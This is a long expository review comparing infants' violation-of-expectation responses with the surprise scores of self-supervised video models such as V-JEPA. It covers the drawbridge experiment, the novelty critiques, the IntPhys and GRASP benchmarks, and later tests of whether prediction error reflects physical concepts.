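# Do self-supervised models form concepts the way infants do?

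## What infants know about objects, causes and agents, and how it is measured

Infants form many expectations about the world in their first year. They look longer than usual at a box that hangs in mid-air with nothing supporting it, and at a person who has always reached for one toy and now reaches for another. Developmental psychologists have collected such findings since the 1980s, mostly from infants too young to speak or follow instructions. The researchers agree more about how infants behave in these experiments than about what infants know or how much of it they had to learn.

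Self-supervised models are artificial neural networks that learn, without human labels, by predicting parts of their own input, such as a blanked-out patch of a video or the next word of a text. Anything such a network learns to predict about hidden balls or reaching hands must therefore come from its data or its design. Researchers now test these models with experiments designed for infants to find out how much they learn. The results bear on the old dispute about human minds. They also matter to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because much of that effort assumes that a system can represent people as agents with goals and preferences.

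### The rotating screen

The standard method for testing infants is called violation of expectation. An experimenter shows an infant an impossible or unlikely event and a matched ordinary one, then compares the reactions. The usual measure is looking time, which psychologists take as a sign of surprise or interest.

The method grew out of a disagreement with Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist whose theory of developmental stages dominated the field for much of the twentieth century. Piaget had noticed that infants younger than about nine months do not lift a cloth to get a toy they have just seen vanish under it, although they can grasp both cloths and toys. He concluded that they lack object permanence, the expectation that an object continues to exist while out of sight. Other psychologists suspected that young infants fail because they cannot yet combine two actions. Baillargeon, Spelke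 and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, looked for a test that required infants only to watch.

Twenty-one infants, on average five months and twelve days old, each sat on a parent's lap in front of a small stage. A wooden screen lying flat on the stage swung up and away from the infant like a drawbridge, came down flat on the far side, and swung back, turning 180 degrees each way. The infants watched this repeatedly until they lost interest, a phase called habituation. It ended when an infant's looking time over three trials in a row had dropped to half or less of what it had been over the first three. Most infants needed about seven trials.

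Then an experimenter placed a yellow box with red stars behind the screen, in its path. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back. In the impossible event, the screen rose, hid the box and continued through the full 180 degrees, then returned to reveal the box intact. A one-way mirror and a second, identical stage produced the illusion. The habituation event used the same mirror, so the infants had already seen its faint flicker. Each infant saw the two events in alternation, up to three times each. Observers who could see the infant but not the stage recorded when the infant was looking, and the parents wore glasses that blocked their view.

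The impossible event used the full swing, which the infants had already grown tired of, while the possible event used a new, shorter swing. An infant who followed only the screen's motion should therefore have looked longer at the possible event. The infants looked longer at the impossible one, whichever they saw first, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004). To find the full swing odd, an infant must expect both that the box is still where it was and that one solid object cannot pass through another.

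To check whether infants simply prefer to watch a larger swing, Baillargeon and colleagues tested 22 more infants with the box beside the screen, so that both swings were possible. These infants showed no overall preference, although those who saw the full swing first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials. The full swing therefore attracted some attention by itself, but not enough to explain the main result.

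### Surprise or mere novelty

The sharpest attack on this experiment came fifteen years later. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, pointed out that infants do not always prefer what is new. When they have not finished taking something in, they often prefer to go on looking at it. The argument is easiest to follow in symbols. Let L be an infant's general level of looking, and B the effect of a box that was absent during habituation. Let C be the amount that a change in the screen's swing adds to looking (an unchanged swing subtracts it), and P the amount that impossibility adds (a possible event subtracts it). After habituation to the full swing, the predictions are:

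- impossible event: L + B − C + P
- possible event: L + B + C − P

The difference is 2P − 2C. It is positive if infants react to impossibility (P is above zero). It is also positive if they know nothing about solid objects and merely prefer the familiar swing (P is zero and C is negative). The two test events of 1985 cannot distinguish these cases.

Bogartz and colleagues therefore divided 36 infants into three equal groups, habituated each group to a different event, and tested all of them on four events. In a further experiment, 52 infants saw a swing either three or seven times before the test. Infants who saw it only three times were more likely to prefer the familiar swing, as the objection predicts. Bogartz and colleagues found that familiarity and novelty explained the looking times without considering whether an event was impossible.

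*The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) gives the fullest reply. Baillargeon co-invented the method and so has an interest in defending it, but several of the paper's points are hard to answer. If infants simply liked the familiar swing, they should have liked it just as much with the box off to one side, and over the whole control experiment they did not. Age and speed of habituation also count against this explanation. *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) repeated the test with younger infants. Among the three-and-a-half-month-olds, those who habituated quickly looked longer at the impossible event, while those who never habituated looked equally at both. If infants preferred the familiar swing because they had not finished processing it, the pattern should have been the reverse.

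Other experiments skip the habituation phase, so infants see no earlier events that could make the test events seem familiar or novel. In one, infants aged four and a half months watched a gloved hand let go of a box either on a platform or in mid-air beside it. The box stayed where it was in both cases. Infants looked longer at the box in mid-air, but not when the hand kept hold of it.

Margoni and colleagues also emphasize experiments in which a hint removes the surprise. In one, a toy rabbit passes behind a screen with a high window but does not appear in the window. Infants aged five and a half months look longer when the rabbit is tall enough that it should have appeared than when it is short enough to stay hidden. The difference disappears if they first see two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, presumably because two rabbits would explain why none appeared in the window.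 This result is hard to explain as a preference for one visual pattern over another.

The best evidence on the field as a whole is a meta-analysis by Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, which pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged three to twelve months, on both objects and agents. On average, infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at the unexpected test event than at the expected one, which measures the effect of unexpectedness. The same infants looked about 1.7 seconds longer at the expected test event than at the last event of the habituation phase. This measures the effect of visual novelty, because the expected test event looked new but was not surprising. Both effects are small, at 0.29 and 0.24 of a standard deviation respectively.

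Different factors predict how strongly infants react to unexpected events and to visual novelty, which suggests that surprise is not just a response to novelty. Infants who habituated faster showed a stronger rebound to visual novelty but no stronger reaction to unexpected events. Older infants reacted less to unexpected events than younger ones did, but their reaction to novelty was no different. Kunin and colleagues also found no sign that the effect of unexpectedness shrank in designs like the rotating screen, where the expected event is more novel than the unexpected one.

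The evidence from violation-of-expectation experiments is not conclusive. One of two tests in the meta-analysis found signs of publication bias, and after correction the effect falls to between 0.17 and 0.23, still above zero. The preregistered study *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* measured the pupils of 21 infants across four domains of knowledge and reached the conclusion in its title, but a sample of 21 could easily miss an effect of this size. In a handful of experiments, infants look longer at the expected event. Margoni and colleagues offer explanations for these results, such as wariness of a character who has behaved unfairly, but admit that they are tentative. Because researchers can explain longer looking at either event afterwards, they need to fix their predictions in advance.

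Paulus (2022), in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, would abandon the method because interpreting its results can require too many assumptions. We need few assumptions to infer from a preference between two faces that infants can tell them apart, but many to infer from looking times that they understand false beliefs in a scene with self-moving boxes and a moving toy watermelon. One is that infants attend to the features the experimenter cares about and ignore the rest. This criticism seems right about elaborate social scenes but less damaging for simple physical events, such as a floating box, where there is good evidence that infants respond to more than visual novelty. We can't tell from looking times alone whether they are responding to a concept of a solid object or a well-learned regularity.

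Margoni and colleagues hold that the method shows only whether infants detect a violation, not how much it surprises them. Twice the difference in looking time does not mean twice the surprise, because the difference also depends on the number of trials, the infants' tiredness and chance. Researchers can therefore ask whether infants and a model detect the same violations, but they have no good reason to expect the sizes of the two reactions to match.

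### A timetable

Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, tested object unity, the perception of a partly hidden thing as one whole. They showed four-month-olds an object whose middle was hidden behind a nearer one. When the two visible ends moved together, the infants afterwards treated a single connected object as familiar and two separate pieces as new. Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe a test of solidity that is simpler than the drawbridge. A ball rolls behind a screen towards a wall, and the screen lifts to show the ball resting either against the near side of the wall or, impossibly, beyond it. Infants look longer when the ball is beyond the wall.

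| Expectation | Age of success | What infants respond to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 2½ months | An object vanishes behind one screen and reappears from behind another without crossing the gap | Margoni and colleagues |
| Solidity | 3½ months in fast habituators | A screen swings through the place where a hidden box stands | Baillargeon |
| Object unity | 4 months | Two ends that moved together turn out to be separate pieces | Kellman and Spelke |
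| Gravity | 4½ months | A box stays in mid-air after a hand lets go | Margoni and colleagues |
| Collisions | 10 months | A causal event replaces a non-causal one, or the reverse | Paulus |
| Collisions, with size | 11 months | A small cylinder knocks a toy further than a medium one did | Margoni and colleagues |
| Goal attribution, by preference | 3 months if the person is visible from the waist up | A person who always chose one object reaches for another | Margoni and colleagues |
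| Goal attribution, by efficiency | 9 to 12 months with animated shapes | An agent takes a detour round a barrier that has gone | Margoni and colleagues |

Goal attribution means treating an agent's movement as directed at a particular object or outcome. Each age in the table records success in one favourable set-up, and a different display can shift that age by months. For example, three-month-olds succeed on goal-attribution tests when they see a person's whole upper body but fail when they see only a hand.

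Infants also develop each expectation gradually. At three and a half months they notice that a tall object should not disappear behind a short screen, but they do not notice the same impossibility with a short container until about seven and a half months, with a short cover until twelve, and with a short tube until fourteen. Expectations about support develop just as slowly. By six and a half months infants expect a box to stay up if at least half of its base rests on something. They apply this rule too strictly, and at seven and a half months they look longer at a box properly balanced on a narrow support under its middle third. Such errors are some of the best evidence that infants' own expectations drive their looking, because the events they react to are physically possible.

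### When looking and reaching disagree

Infants show object permanence at eight or nine months in the cloth test, but at three and a half months or earlier in looking tests. Baillargeon and colleagues argued in 1985 that the delay comes from the difficulty of combining two actions, one on the cloth and one on the toy. They considered poor memory an unlikely explanation because their infants had kept track of a hidden box for at least three seconds, and few search tasks require longer.

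That explanation has a problem, because young infants can perform a two-step action to get a toy they can see. Bogartz and colleagues cite experiments from the late 1990s which suggest that infants' difficulty with hidden toys is more basic. Margoni and colleagues now favour the explanation that infants can keep a hidden object in mind and can plan two steps, but that the total load of doing both together is still too much for them. Critics of the looking experiments concluded instead that looking reveals only a precursor of the concept, too weak to act on. Spelke (2024) replies in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know* that studies of exploratory reaching corroborate all the findings on objects in her book. The dispute is also relevant to machines, because a network may register an impossible event in its predictions and still be unable to use a hidden object's location to do anything.

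### Where the expectations come from

Piaget argued that infants build their knowledge through action. In his account, young infants treat a hidden toy as if it no longer exists, and an infant who looks back to where it was is repeating an action that once brought it into view. Infants come to understand that objects exist independently of their actions as they discover that many different actions, such as lifting a cushion or groping behind it, can reveal the same object. They develop this understanding together with those of space, time and causality, because all of these are aspects of the one world they have learned to act in. The early looking results undermine his dates, but they are less of a problem for his general idea that infants learn through action. Other evidence supports that idea. Three-month-olds can make sense of another person's mittened reach after they have picked up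 toys with Velcro mittens themselves, but not without that experience.

The core knowledge hypothesis holds that infants have innate or very early systems for representing a few basic kinds of thing. *Core systems in human cognition* (Kinzler and Spelke, 2007) proposed four systems, for objects, agents, number and geometry, and a possible fifth. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2023) lists six. Each system handles its own domain, works automatically, and sits between perception and explicit belief. A system counts as innate if it already works the first time the infant gets usable information about the things it covers. The hypothesis is more modest than its critics sometimes suppose, since Spelke grants that infants' object representations do not distinguish a toy duck from a shoe.

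Susan Carey, a psychologist at Harvard, shares much of this view and adds a theory of later development. *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (Carey, 2011) argues that some innate representations are already conceptual, not merely sensory, and that later development includes episodes of qualitative change, which leave adults with concepts that infants did not have in any form. Baillargeon proposes that infants start with innate principles, such as persistence and gravity, and gradually learn which features of a scene matter, one kind of event at a time. That would explain why they master events involving screens months before those involving tubes.

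The remaining family of accounts holds that infants start with little more than senses and general ways of learning. For example, on a statistical account of social understanding, infants learn regularities in what people do and use them to predict the next action, with no notion of a goal or a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* separately discusses two positions in between. One is rational constructivism, which holds that infants begin with some structure and revise it by weighing evidence, and the other is an account centred on agency, which is closer to Piaget's.

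An infant's age alone can't settle whether knowledge of objects is innate or learned. A ten-week-old has already spent hundreds of hours looking at things, and a fast enough learner could have picked up object permanence by then. This is why Spelke puts so much weight on studies of animals raised under controlled conditions, and why a model that starts with no knowledge of objects is informative. If it acquires an infant's expectations from video, then innate knowledge of objects isn't necessary for them, though infants may still have it. Spelke complains, fairly, that developmental psychologists have often assumed knowledge is learned until someone proves otherwise, which lets empiricists avoid testing their own claims.

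### How self-supervised models learn

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable values. Training changes those values a little at a time to reduce an error. In supervised learning, the error comes from human labels, as when the network outputs "cat" and the label is "dog". In self-supervised learning, a program hides part of the input, the network predicts it from the rest, and the hidden part serves as the correct answer. With video, the program typically cuts a clip into small blocks that each span a few frames and hides a large share of them. It can also hide the end of the clip, so the network must predict what happens next.

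The designers must choose what the network predicts. The direct option is to predict pixels and measure the error as the average squared difference between predicted and actual colour values. Every part of the picture then counts toward the error. The network cannot predict which way each leaf on a tree will flutter, so it produces a blur that averages the possible outcomes, and the leaves may add more to the error than a small ball that fails to reappear from behind a wall.

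The alternative is to predict in a learned representation. An encoder network turns a stretch of video into a list of numbers. A predictor network then uses the encoding of the visible portion to estimate the encoding of the hidden portion, and the error is the distance between the estimated and actual encodings. This lets the encoder leave out unpredictable detail. However, the encoder could also turn every video into the same list of numbers, which would reduce the error to zero without the network learning anything. A common safeguard is to compute the target encodings with a second copy of the encoder, which is updated slowly and which the training error does not adjust directly. V-JEPA, a family of video models from Meta, uses roughly this method.

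Contrastive learning fills in no blanks. A program takes two altered versions of one image, or two nearby frames of one video, and training pulls their encodings together while it pushes the encodings of unrelated images apart. For an image a with partner b, a standard form of the error is

−log [ exp(s(a,b)/t) / Σ exp(s(a,k)/t) ]

where s measures the similarity of two encodings, t is a constant that controls how sharply the error punishes near misses, and the sum runs over b and all the unrelated images k. The network in effect predicts which of many candidates shares an origin with a. Such a network can become very good at recognising things, but in its common form it makes no forecast of what happens next.

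For a network that makes predictions, the counterpart of looking time is the surprise score, its prediction error on a video. Researchers show the network a possible and an impossible version of the same scene and check which produces the larger error. The dispute over infant looking applies here too, because simple visual differences can also raise an error measured in pixels. Kunin and colleagues make this connection, noting that some computational models of infancy predict the next frame and others predict at the level of objects and situations. In their view, since infants respond separately to visual and conceptual novelty, a full account of the infant mind would have to include both kinds of prediction.

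### Three ways to resemble an infant

The claim that a model learns as infants do can mean that it ends up with the same abilities, that it acquires them in the same order, or that it learns by the same process from the same input. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A network could match an infant's object permanence but need more video than a person could see in a lifetime, and it could learn in a different order, tracking objects hidden in tubes before objects hidden behind screens.

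Whether a model has the same abilities as an infant is the easiest kind of similarity to test, but the results can mislead because a system can pass or fail for reasons unrelated to the concept. *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Voudouris, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested software agents that learn from rewards rather than through self-supervision. The agents had to find rewards in a virtual arena, where some rolled out of sight. An agent can solve many of these tasks by heading for the last place it saw the reward, without representing that the reward still exists. Voudouris and colleagues therefore added tasks in which the lights go out while the reward is still rolling, as well as versions in which nothing is hidden. The best trained agent passed 20% of all tasks, while a simple hand-written program with no memory for unseen objects passed 43%. Children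 aged four to seven passed 74% of a smaller selection. The trained agents often failed even when the reward was in plain view, so their failures are weak evidence that they lack object permanence in particular.

To compare the order of acquisition, researchers can save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and give each one the infant tests. Matching the coarse timetable is weak evidence that a model develops as infants do, because some tasks may be harder than others for any learner. The finer pattern is a stricter test. If a model follows it, its surprise score should rise for an impossible height behind a screen long before it rises for one in a tube. The model should also go through a phase in which the score rises for a box that is properly balanced on a narrow support.

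The most demanding claim is that models and infants learn by the same process from the same input. Training a model on child's-eye video, recorded by cameras on the heads of infants and young children, brings its input closer to theirs. If a model learned object permanence from this video, that would show that the video contains enough information to learn it. But infants also handle objects, and video does not record what they feel. At ten and a half months, infants do not normally notice when a green ball goes behind a narrow screen and a red one comes out, but they do notice if they have held both balls beforehand.

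## Testing video models with impossible events

Early attempts to give machines an infant's expectations about objects usually supplied part of the answer in advance. Piloto, Weinstein, Battaglia and Botvinick introduced the best-known example, PLATO, in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (2022). PLATO learned from simulated videos how objects move, and its prediction error was larger for impossible events than for matched possible ones. But its input included masks that marked which pixels belonged to which object, so it did not have to learn that a scene consists of separate objects. The team also published its test videos as the Physical Concepts dataset, which researchers still use.

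In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's V-JEPA, which starts from random values and learns only from raw video.

### How to compute a surprise score

Garrido and colleagues froze the trained network and computed its error on each test video in five steps.

1. Take a short window of the video. On IntPhys, one of their three benchmarks, a window has 16 frames and lasts about two seconds. The first C frames are the context and the remaining M frames are the future.
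2. The encoder processes the context frames, and from the result the predictor estimates the encoding of the future frames.
3. A second copy of the encoder processes the whole window, and the program keeps only its encoding of the future frames. This is the record of what actually happened.
4. The absolute difference between the estimated and the actual encoding is the error for that window.
5. The window moves forward by two frames and the calculation repeats to the end of the video. The average over all windows is the video's surprise score.

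In symbols, the error for a window that starts at frame t is

S(t) = ‖ p( f( frames t to t+C ) ) − g( frames t to t+C+M ) ‖

where f is the encoder, p the predictor, g the second encoder with only its future frames kept, and the double bars stand for the absolute difference. For a matched pair of videos, the test then looks at

score difference = error on the impossible video − error on the possible video

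A positive difference counts as correct, so guessing gives 50%.

Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen in two videos but comes out in only one, and three windows cover each video. The errors might be 0.55, 0.57 and 0.56 for the possible video, and 0.55, 0.57 and 0.59 for the impossible one. The averages are 0.560 and 0.570, a difference of +0.010, so the network gets this pair right. These numbers are invented, but their scale is realistic. On the object permanence videos of IntPhys, Garrido and colleagues measured an average error of 0.560 for possible videos and an average difference within pairs of 0.008. The impossible event therefore raises the error by a little over 1% on average.

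The possible videos differ from one another by more than that (standard deviation 0.016), so researchers compare matched pairs. For judging a single video, the highest error in any window works better than the average because it depends less on how hard the rest of the scene is to predict.

### What V-JEPA detects

IntPhys uses simulated scenes to test object permanence, continuity (objects do not jump from place to place) and shape constancy (objects do not change shape). GRASP is also simulated but covers a wider range of properties, and InfLevel-lab uses videos of real objects. V-JEPA was not trained on any of the three. The largest V-JEPA model correctly identified the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab.

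Garrido and colleagues also scored 20 untrained networks with the same design and random values as a control, because some pairs differ in ways unrelated to physics that even a random network can pick up on. On GRASP, the untrained networks scored up to 58% on a single property. V-JEPA was the only system tested that clearly beat them on all three benchmarks. VideoMAEv2, a network that fills in hidden patches pixel by pixel, did only slightly better than the untrained networks. V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 also learned from different videos, so the comparison between them is only suggestive. Two models from 2024 that take video but answer in text also did only slightly better than the untrained networks, but their results don't show what such models can do now.

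Garrido and colleagues trained five copies of a somewhat smaller V-JEPA to break the results down by property. The table shows the copies' average accuracy in percent, with the untrained networks' accuracy in brackets. A dash means the breakdown has no result.

| Property | IntPhys | GRASP | InfLevel-lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 85.7 (51.4) | 70.7 (54.1) | 72.1 (52.5) |
| Continuity | 86.3 (51.2) | 65.0 (55.0) | – |
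| Shape constancy | 83.7 (51.7) | – | – |
| Support | – | 98.1 (58.4) | – |
| Gravity | – | 74.9 (55.3) | no significant gain |
| Inertia | – | 62.0 (54.3) | – |
| Solidity | – | no significant gain | no significant gain |
| Colour constancy | – | no significant gain | – |
| Collision | – | no significant gain | – |

V-JEPA does well on properties of a single object, except colour, and badly when one object has to stop or push another. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may be rare in the training videos, that the frame rate may be too low to capture them, or that a system may need to handle objects itself to learn about them. The InfLevel-lab failures on gravity and solidity are due to limited memory. An earlier clip shows whether a container has a bottom, and the network cannot remember that clip by the time the test event begins, so it could not pass even if it had learned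 about gravity.

### The choice of context length

The number of context frames affects the score, and the best number isn't known in advance. Garrido and colleagues tried several numbers for each property, both for V-JEPA and for every system they compared it with, and reported the best score as the best performance each system can reach. This is fair between systems, but it raises all the scores. It also relies on knowing which property is being tested, which infants aren't told, as they acknowledge.

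This objection doesn't apply to the IntPhys result, because the program took the smallest error across all context lengths at each starting frame, so there was no best length to pick. V-JEPA also succeeded on the benchmark's private test set, which has 3,600 videos per property. Its error rate on pairs was below 0.3% for all three properties, compared with 12.5% to 30% for people recruited online. V-JEPA made far more errors when judging videos one at a time (19% for object permanence), though still fewer than people did (24%).

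The GRASP result is less secure. In *Time-JEPA*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, V-JEPA 2.1, on 2,048 GRASP pairs, always with two frames of context. It averaged 50.7% across eight properties. The fixed context probably doesn't fully explain the low score, because Garrido and colleagues had found that it lowered the original V-JEPA's performance only slightly.

The average also combines very different scores: V-JEPA 2.1 got 100% on support, 82% on solidity and 0% on collision. Random guessing would get about half of the 128 collision pairs right, so something must systematically make the model's prediction error higher for the possible videos. In GRASP's impossible collisions, an object stays still when another one hits it. A still object is presumably easier to predict than one that starts to move, and this may outweigh any effect of the violation of physics. Li and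 colleagues trained the model further on driving, robot and human-motion videos together with physical measurements such as speed and joint angle. This raised the average to 57.8%, but the collision score only reached 11%.

### How much video it takes

V-JEPA's training data matters more than the exact form of its training task. When Garrido and colleagues hid random patches instead of large blocks, accuracy on IntPhys fell by only about five points. Hiding the end of each clip, which is closer to the test task, lowered accuracy slightly. By contrast, training only on short clips of hand movements, such as throwing, left the network almost at chance. Tutorial videos, such as cooking lessons, worked best. A small network with 115 million adjustable values still scored above 85%.

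The tutorial collection contains about 15 years of video. The network did well with only 1,289 hours of it, and with 128 hours, less time than a ten-week-old has spent awake, it still scored above 70% on each of the three IntPhys properties. But Garrido and colleagues kept the total amount of training constant at about 30 years of video, so the network went through those 128 hours roughly two thousand times, whereas an infant sees each event once. The experiment shows that a fairly small sample of the world contains enough information to learn these regularities, but not that one pass through it would be enough.

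Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can acquire an understanding of intuitive physics through a general learning principle, without hardwired core knowledge. Quanta Magazine's *How One AI Model Creates a Physical Intuition of Its Environment* (2025) quotes Micha Heilbron, a cognitive scientist at the University of Amsterdam, who finds it compelling that intuitive physics can be learned without innate assumptions. The conclusion holds only if the network learned its expectations from data and those expectations are about objects. The results from untrained networks establish the first condition, while most later work concerns the second.

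### Richer scenes and longer gaps

The hardest follow-up is *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,416 realistic simulated videos that three of the V-JEPA paper's authors helped to build. In every scene, something goes out of view, either behind an obstacle or because the camera turns away, and objects can stay hidden for longer than in earlier benchmarks. The scenes test permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability (objects keep their shape and structure).

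As in the original IntPhys, the videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by bricks, and it either continues straight or bounces off course. Bouncing is impossible on the clear path, and continuing straight is impossible on the blocked one. A network whose error depended only on the ball's motion would get the pair of videos for one path right and the pair for the other wrong, and so score 50%.

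| System | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

The scores are percentages from Bordes and colleagues. Each model's score on the main set is the best of about a dozen runs with different settings, so these scores are, if anything, too high. Meta keeps the answers to the held-out set private, and its *Leaderboard* accepts only submitted predictions.

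Bordes and colleagues class Cosmos with the models that predict pixels, because it predicts in the compressed code of a system built to regenerate images. Yet Cosmos scored 85% on IntPhys, so a learned representation of V-JEPA's kind is not the only way to score high there. It is also unclear why V-JEPA 2, which learned from a much larger video collection than V-JEPA, did worse on IntPhys.

Bordes and colleagues attribute much of the sharp drop in performance on IntPhys 2 to limited memory. The videos last around ten seconds, and V-JEPA handles three or four seconds at a time. Garrido gave the same explanation to Quanta Magazine. It is plausible, and if it is right, V-JEPA still has object permanence, but only for a few seconds. The drawbridge experiment showed something similar in five-month-olds, who had to keep track of a hidden box for at least three seconds. However, IntPhys 2 changed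 the lighting, textures, camera movement and hiding times all at once, so its results can't show which change caused the failure.

### Other reasons for a high error

A prediction error can rise for many reasons. The surprise score also doesn't account for how confident the network was in its prediction, as Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, pointed out to Quanta Magazine. If the network has no basis for predicting what comes next, its error will be large whatever happens. An infant's surprise, by contrast, is supposed to mean that a definite expectation failed.

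In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, Legris and colleagues (2025) plotted the error frame by frame for several V-JEPA models, including one trained on SAYCam, a collection of child's-eye video. The curves for the possible and the impossible video of a pair were almost the same, whether or not the model got the pair right. They concluded that small fluctuations can easily determine whether a model gets a pair right. This concern applies most strongly when accuracy is near chance, since noise alone could not produce a score of 98%.

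A model's response to an impossible event could reflect something other than physics. Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, point out that an object that suddenly jumps elsewhere breaks a law of physics and also departs from the ordinary visual statistics of motion. To separate the two, they flipped videos from GRASP and IntPhys left to right, flipped them upside down or played them backwards. All three changes preserve the motion statistics. Mirrored events remain physically possible, but events shown upside down or in reverse often do not.

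On GRASP, V-JEPA's error changed as physics would suggest, rising for upside-down and reversed videos but not for mirror images. On IntPhys it did the opposite, rising for mirror images but not for the other two. The missing reaction to reversed videos may be reasonable, since a ball rolling steadily across a floor looks just as plausible backwards. The reaction to mirror images is harder to justify, because mirroring a video doesn't make its physics less plausible. V-JEPA therefore fails this check on IntPhys, the benchmark on which it scored 98%, though these results come from a conference abstract that gives no effect sizes.

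The most direct test shows the same motion in a setting where it is physically possible and in one where it is not. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each setting, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Stopping is possible only when the platform is there, and falling past that height is possible only when there is a gap. They rendered 256 versions of the scene and gave V-JEPA 2 one second of video as context for predicting the next three seconds.

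Stopping produced the higher average error in both settings. Over the gap, the error on the impossible video was therefore 0.0069 higher than on the possible one, which is the correct direction. Over the platform it was 0.0067 lower. Let P be what impossibility adds to the error, and D what stopping adds because a stop is harder to predict than a fall. If both are the same in the two settings, then

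- gap: P + D = 0.0069
- platform: P − D = −0.0067

This gives D = 0.0068 and P = 0.0001, so impossibility contributed almost nothing. Bogartz and colleagues raised the same objection to the drawbridge experiment, where a preference for one motion could look like a reaction to an impossible event. The control with the box off to one side counted against that objection for infants, but the equivalent control confirmed it for V-JEPA 2. If Hristov and colleagues had tested only the gap, their results would have looked like good evidence that the network expects unsupported objects to fall.

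They also showed that a single video's score means little by itself. With a smaller V-JEPA 2 model, they replaced clips with one frame repeated throughout, so that nothing moved. The error was usually higher than for the original clip. Changing the colours of a whole clip lowered the error.

A model's sensitivity to colour matters for other uses of the test too. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small video model that predicts the results of actions, and reports that its error is higher when an object teleports than when the scene is left alone. Hristov and colleagues tested the same model on a task in which a blue disc pushes a grey block. In 233 of 256 scenes, its error was higher when the block abruptly turned blue than when it turned orange, although both changes altered the picture by the same amount and the objects moved the same way.

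None of this invalidates the IntPhys score. IntPhys balances its videos in sets of four, so a simple preference for one motion would give a score of 50%. Hristov and colleagues also tested a newer model on a single family of scenes, which involve solidity and support rather than permanence. Their result agrees with the original V-JEPA's weak solidity scores.

### Where in the picture the error arises

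The standard score averages over the whole picture, but a ball's failure to reappear affects only a small part of it for a short time. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) checked whether the extra error arises where the violation happens. For each pair of possible and impossible videos, they marked the frame where the videos begin to differ and the patches of the picture where the relevant object differs. They then computed the score difference over the whole picture and again over the marked patches only.

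The two can point in opposite directions. In one pair from Physical Concepts, the local difference was +0.069 and the whole-picture difference −0.017, because errors elsewhere in the scene outweighed a correct local reaction. In another pair, the whole-picture difference was barely positive, at +0.0007, and counted as a success, although the local difference was −0.032. For a small V-JEPA that Xu and Cai trained on BabyView, another collection of child's-eye video, the results on 150 pairs at training step 10,000 were:

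| | Correct locally | Wrong locally |
|---|---|---|
| Correct over the whole picture | 47 | 19 |
| Wrong over the whole picture | 24 | 60 |

The two judgements disagree on 43 pairs, or 28.7%. This rate can't be applied to a better model, because this checkpoint had hardly learned the task. It was right on 44% of pairs by the whole-picture score and 47% by the local one, both below chance.

Xu and Cai also tracked how often the two measures agreed during training. Agreement was about 89% before training, fell to about 59% at step 12,000 and returned to about 89% at the end. Two unrelated measures with accuracies near 50% would agree about half the time, so at the lowest point the whole-picture score carried little information about the local one. After agreement recovered, accuracy on Physical Concepts was still near 50%, and both measures were wrong on a large group of pairs. The local differences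 grew larger on the pairs that both measures got right, so the network's response to some violations became stronger, but it did not detect many more of them.

For other models, the local score sometimes raises accuracy and sometimes lowers it. On continuity, a V-JEPA trained on SAYCam dropped from about 80% to 54%, so most of its apparent success came from parts of the video where nothing impossible was happening. The large V-JEPA that Garrido and colleagues had tested rose from about 68% to 73%. This modestly supports their interpretation, since the model's error tends to rise where the object breaks the rule. That support does not extend to directional inertia, on which all four models in the study scored below 50% by both measures.

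### From a score to a concept

A correct surprise score shows that a network's predictions fit the possible video better than the impossible one. We can infer a concept of solidity from this only if the difference in surprise depends on solidity even when everything else changes. The difference should reverse when the platform is removed, stay the same in a mirror image, and come from the patch where one object passes through another. A concept should also carry over from plain scenes to cluttered ones. V-JEPA models have passed some of these checks for permanence and continuity in simple scenes, but V-JEPA 2 failed the platform test outright.

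A wrong score doesn't prove that a concept is missing either. The network may have lost information about the relevant event, as in the container videos, or the impossible video may be easier to predict. The network may also contain information that its error does not reflect. Hristov and colleagues trained a simple classifier on V-JEPA 2's internal activity, and the classifier could tell possible from impossible IntPhys 2 events in new scenes 58% of the time, a little above chance. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) used a more powerful classifier in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* and got 76% accuracy from VideoMAE, which predicts pixels, and 78% from V-JEPA 2. The two kinds of network may therefore differ less in the information they contain than their surprise scores suggest.

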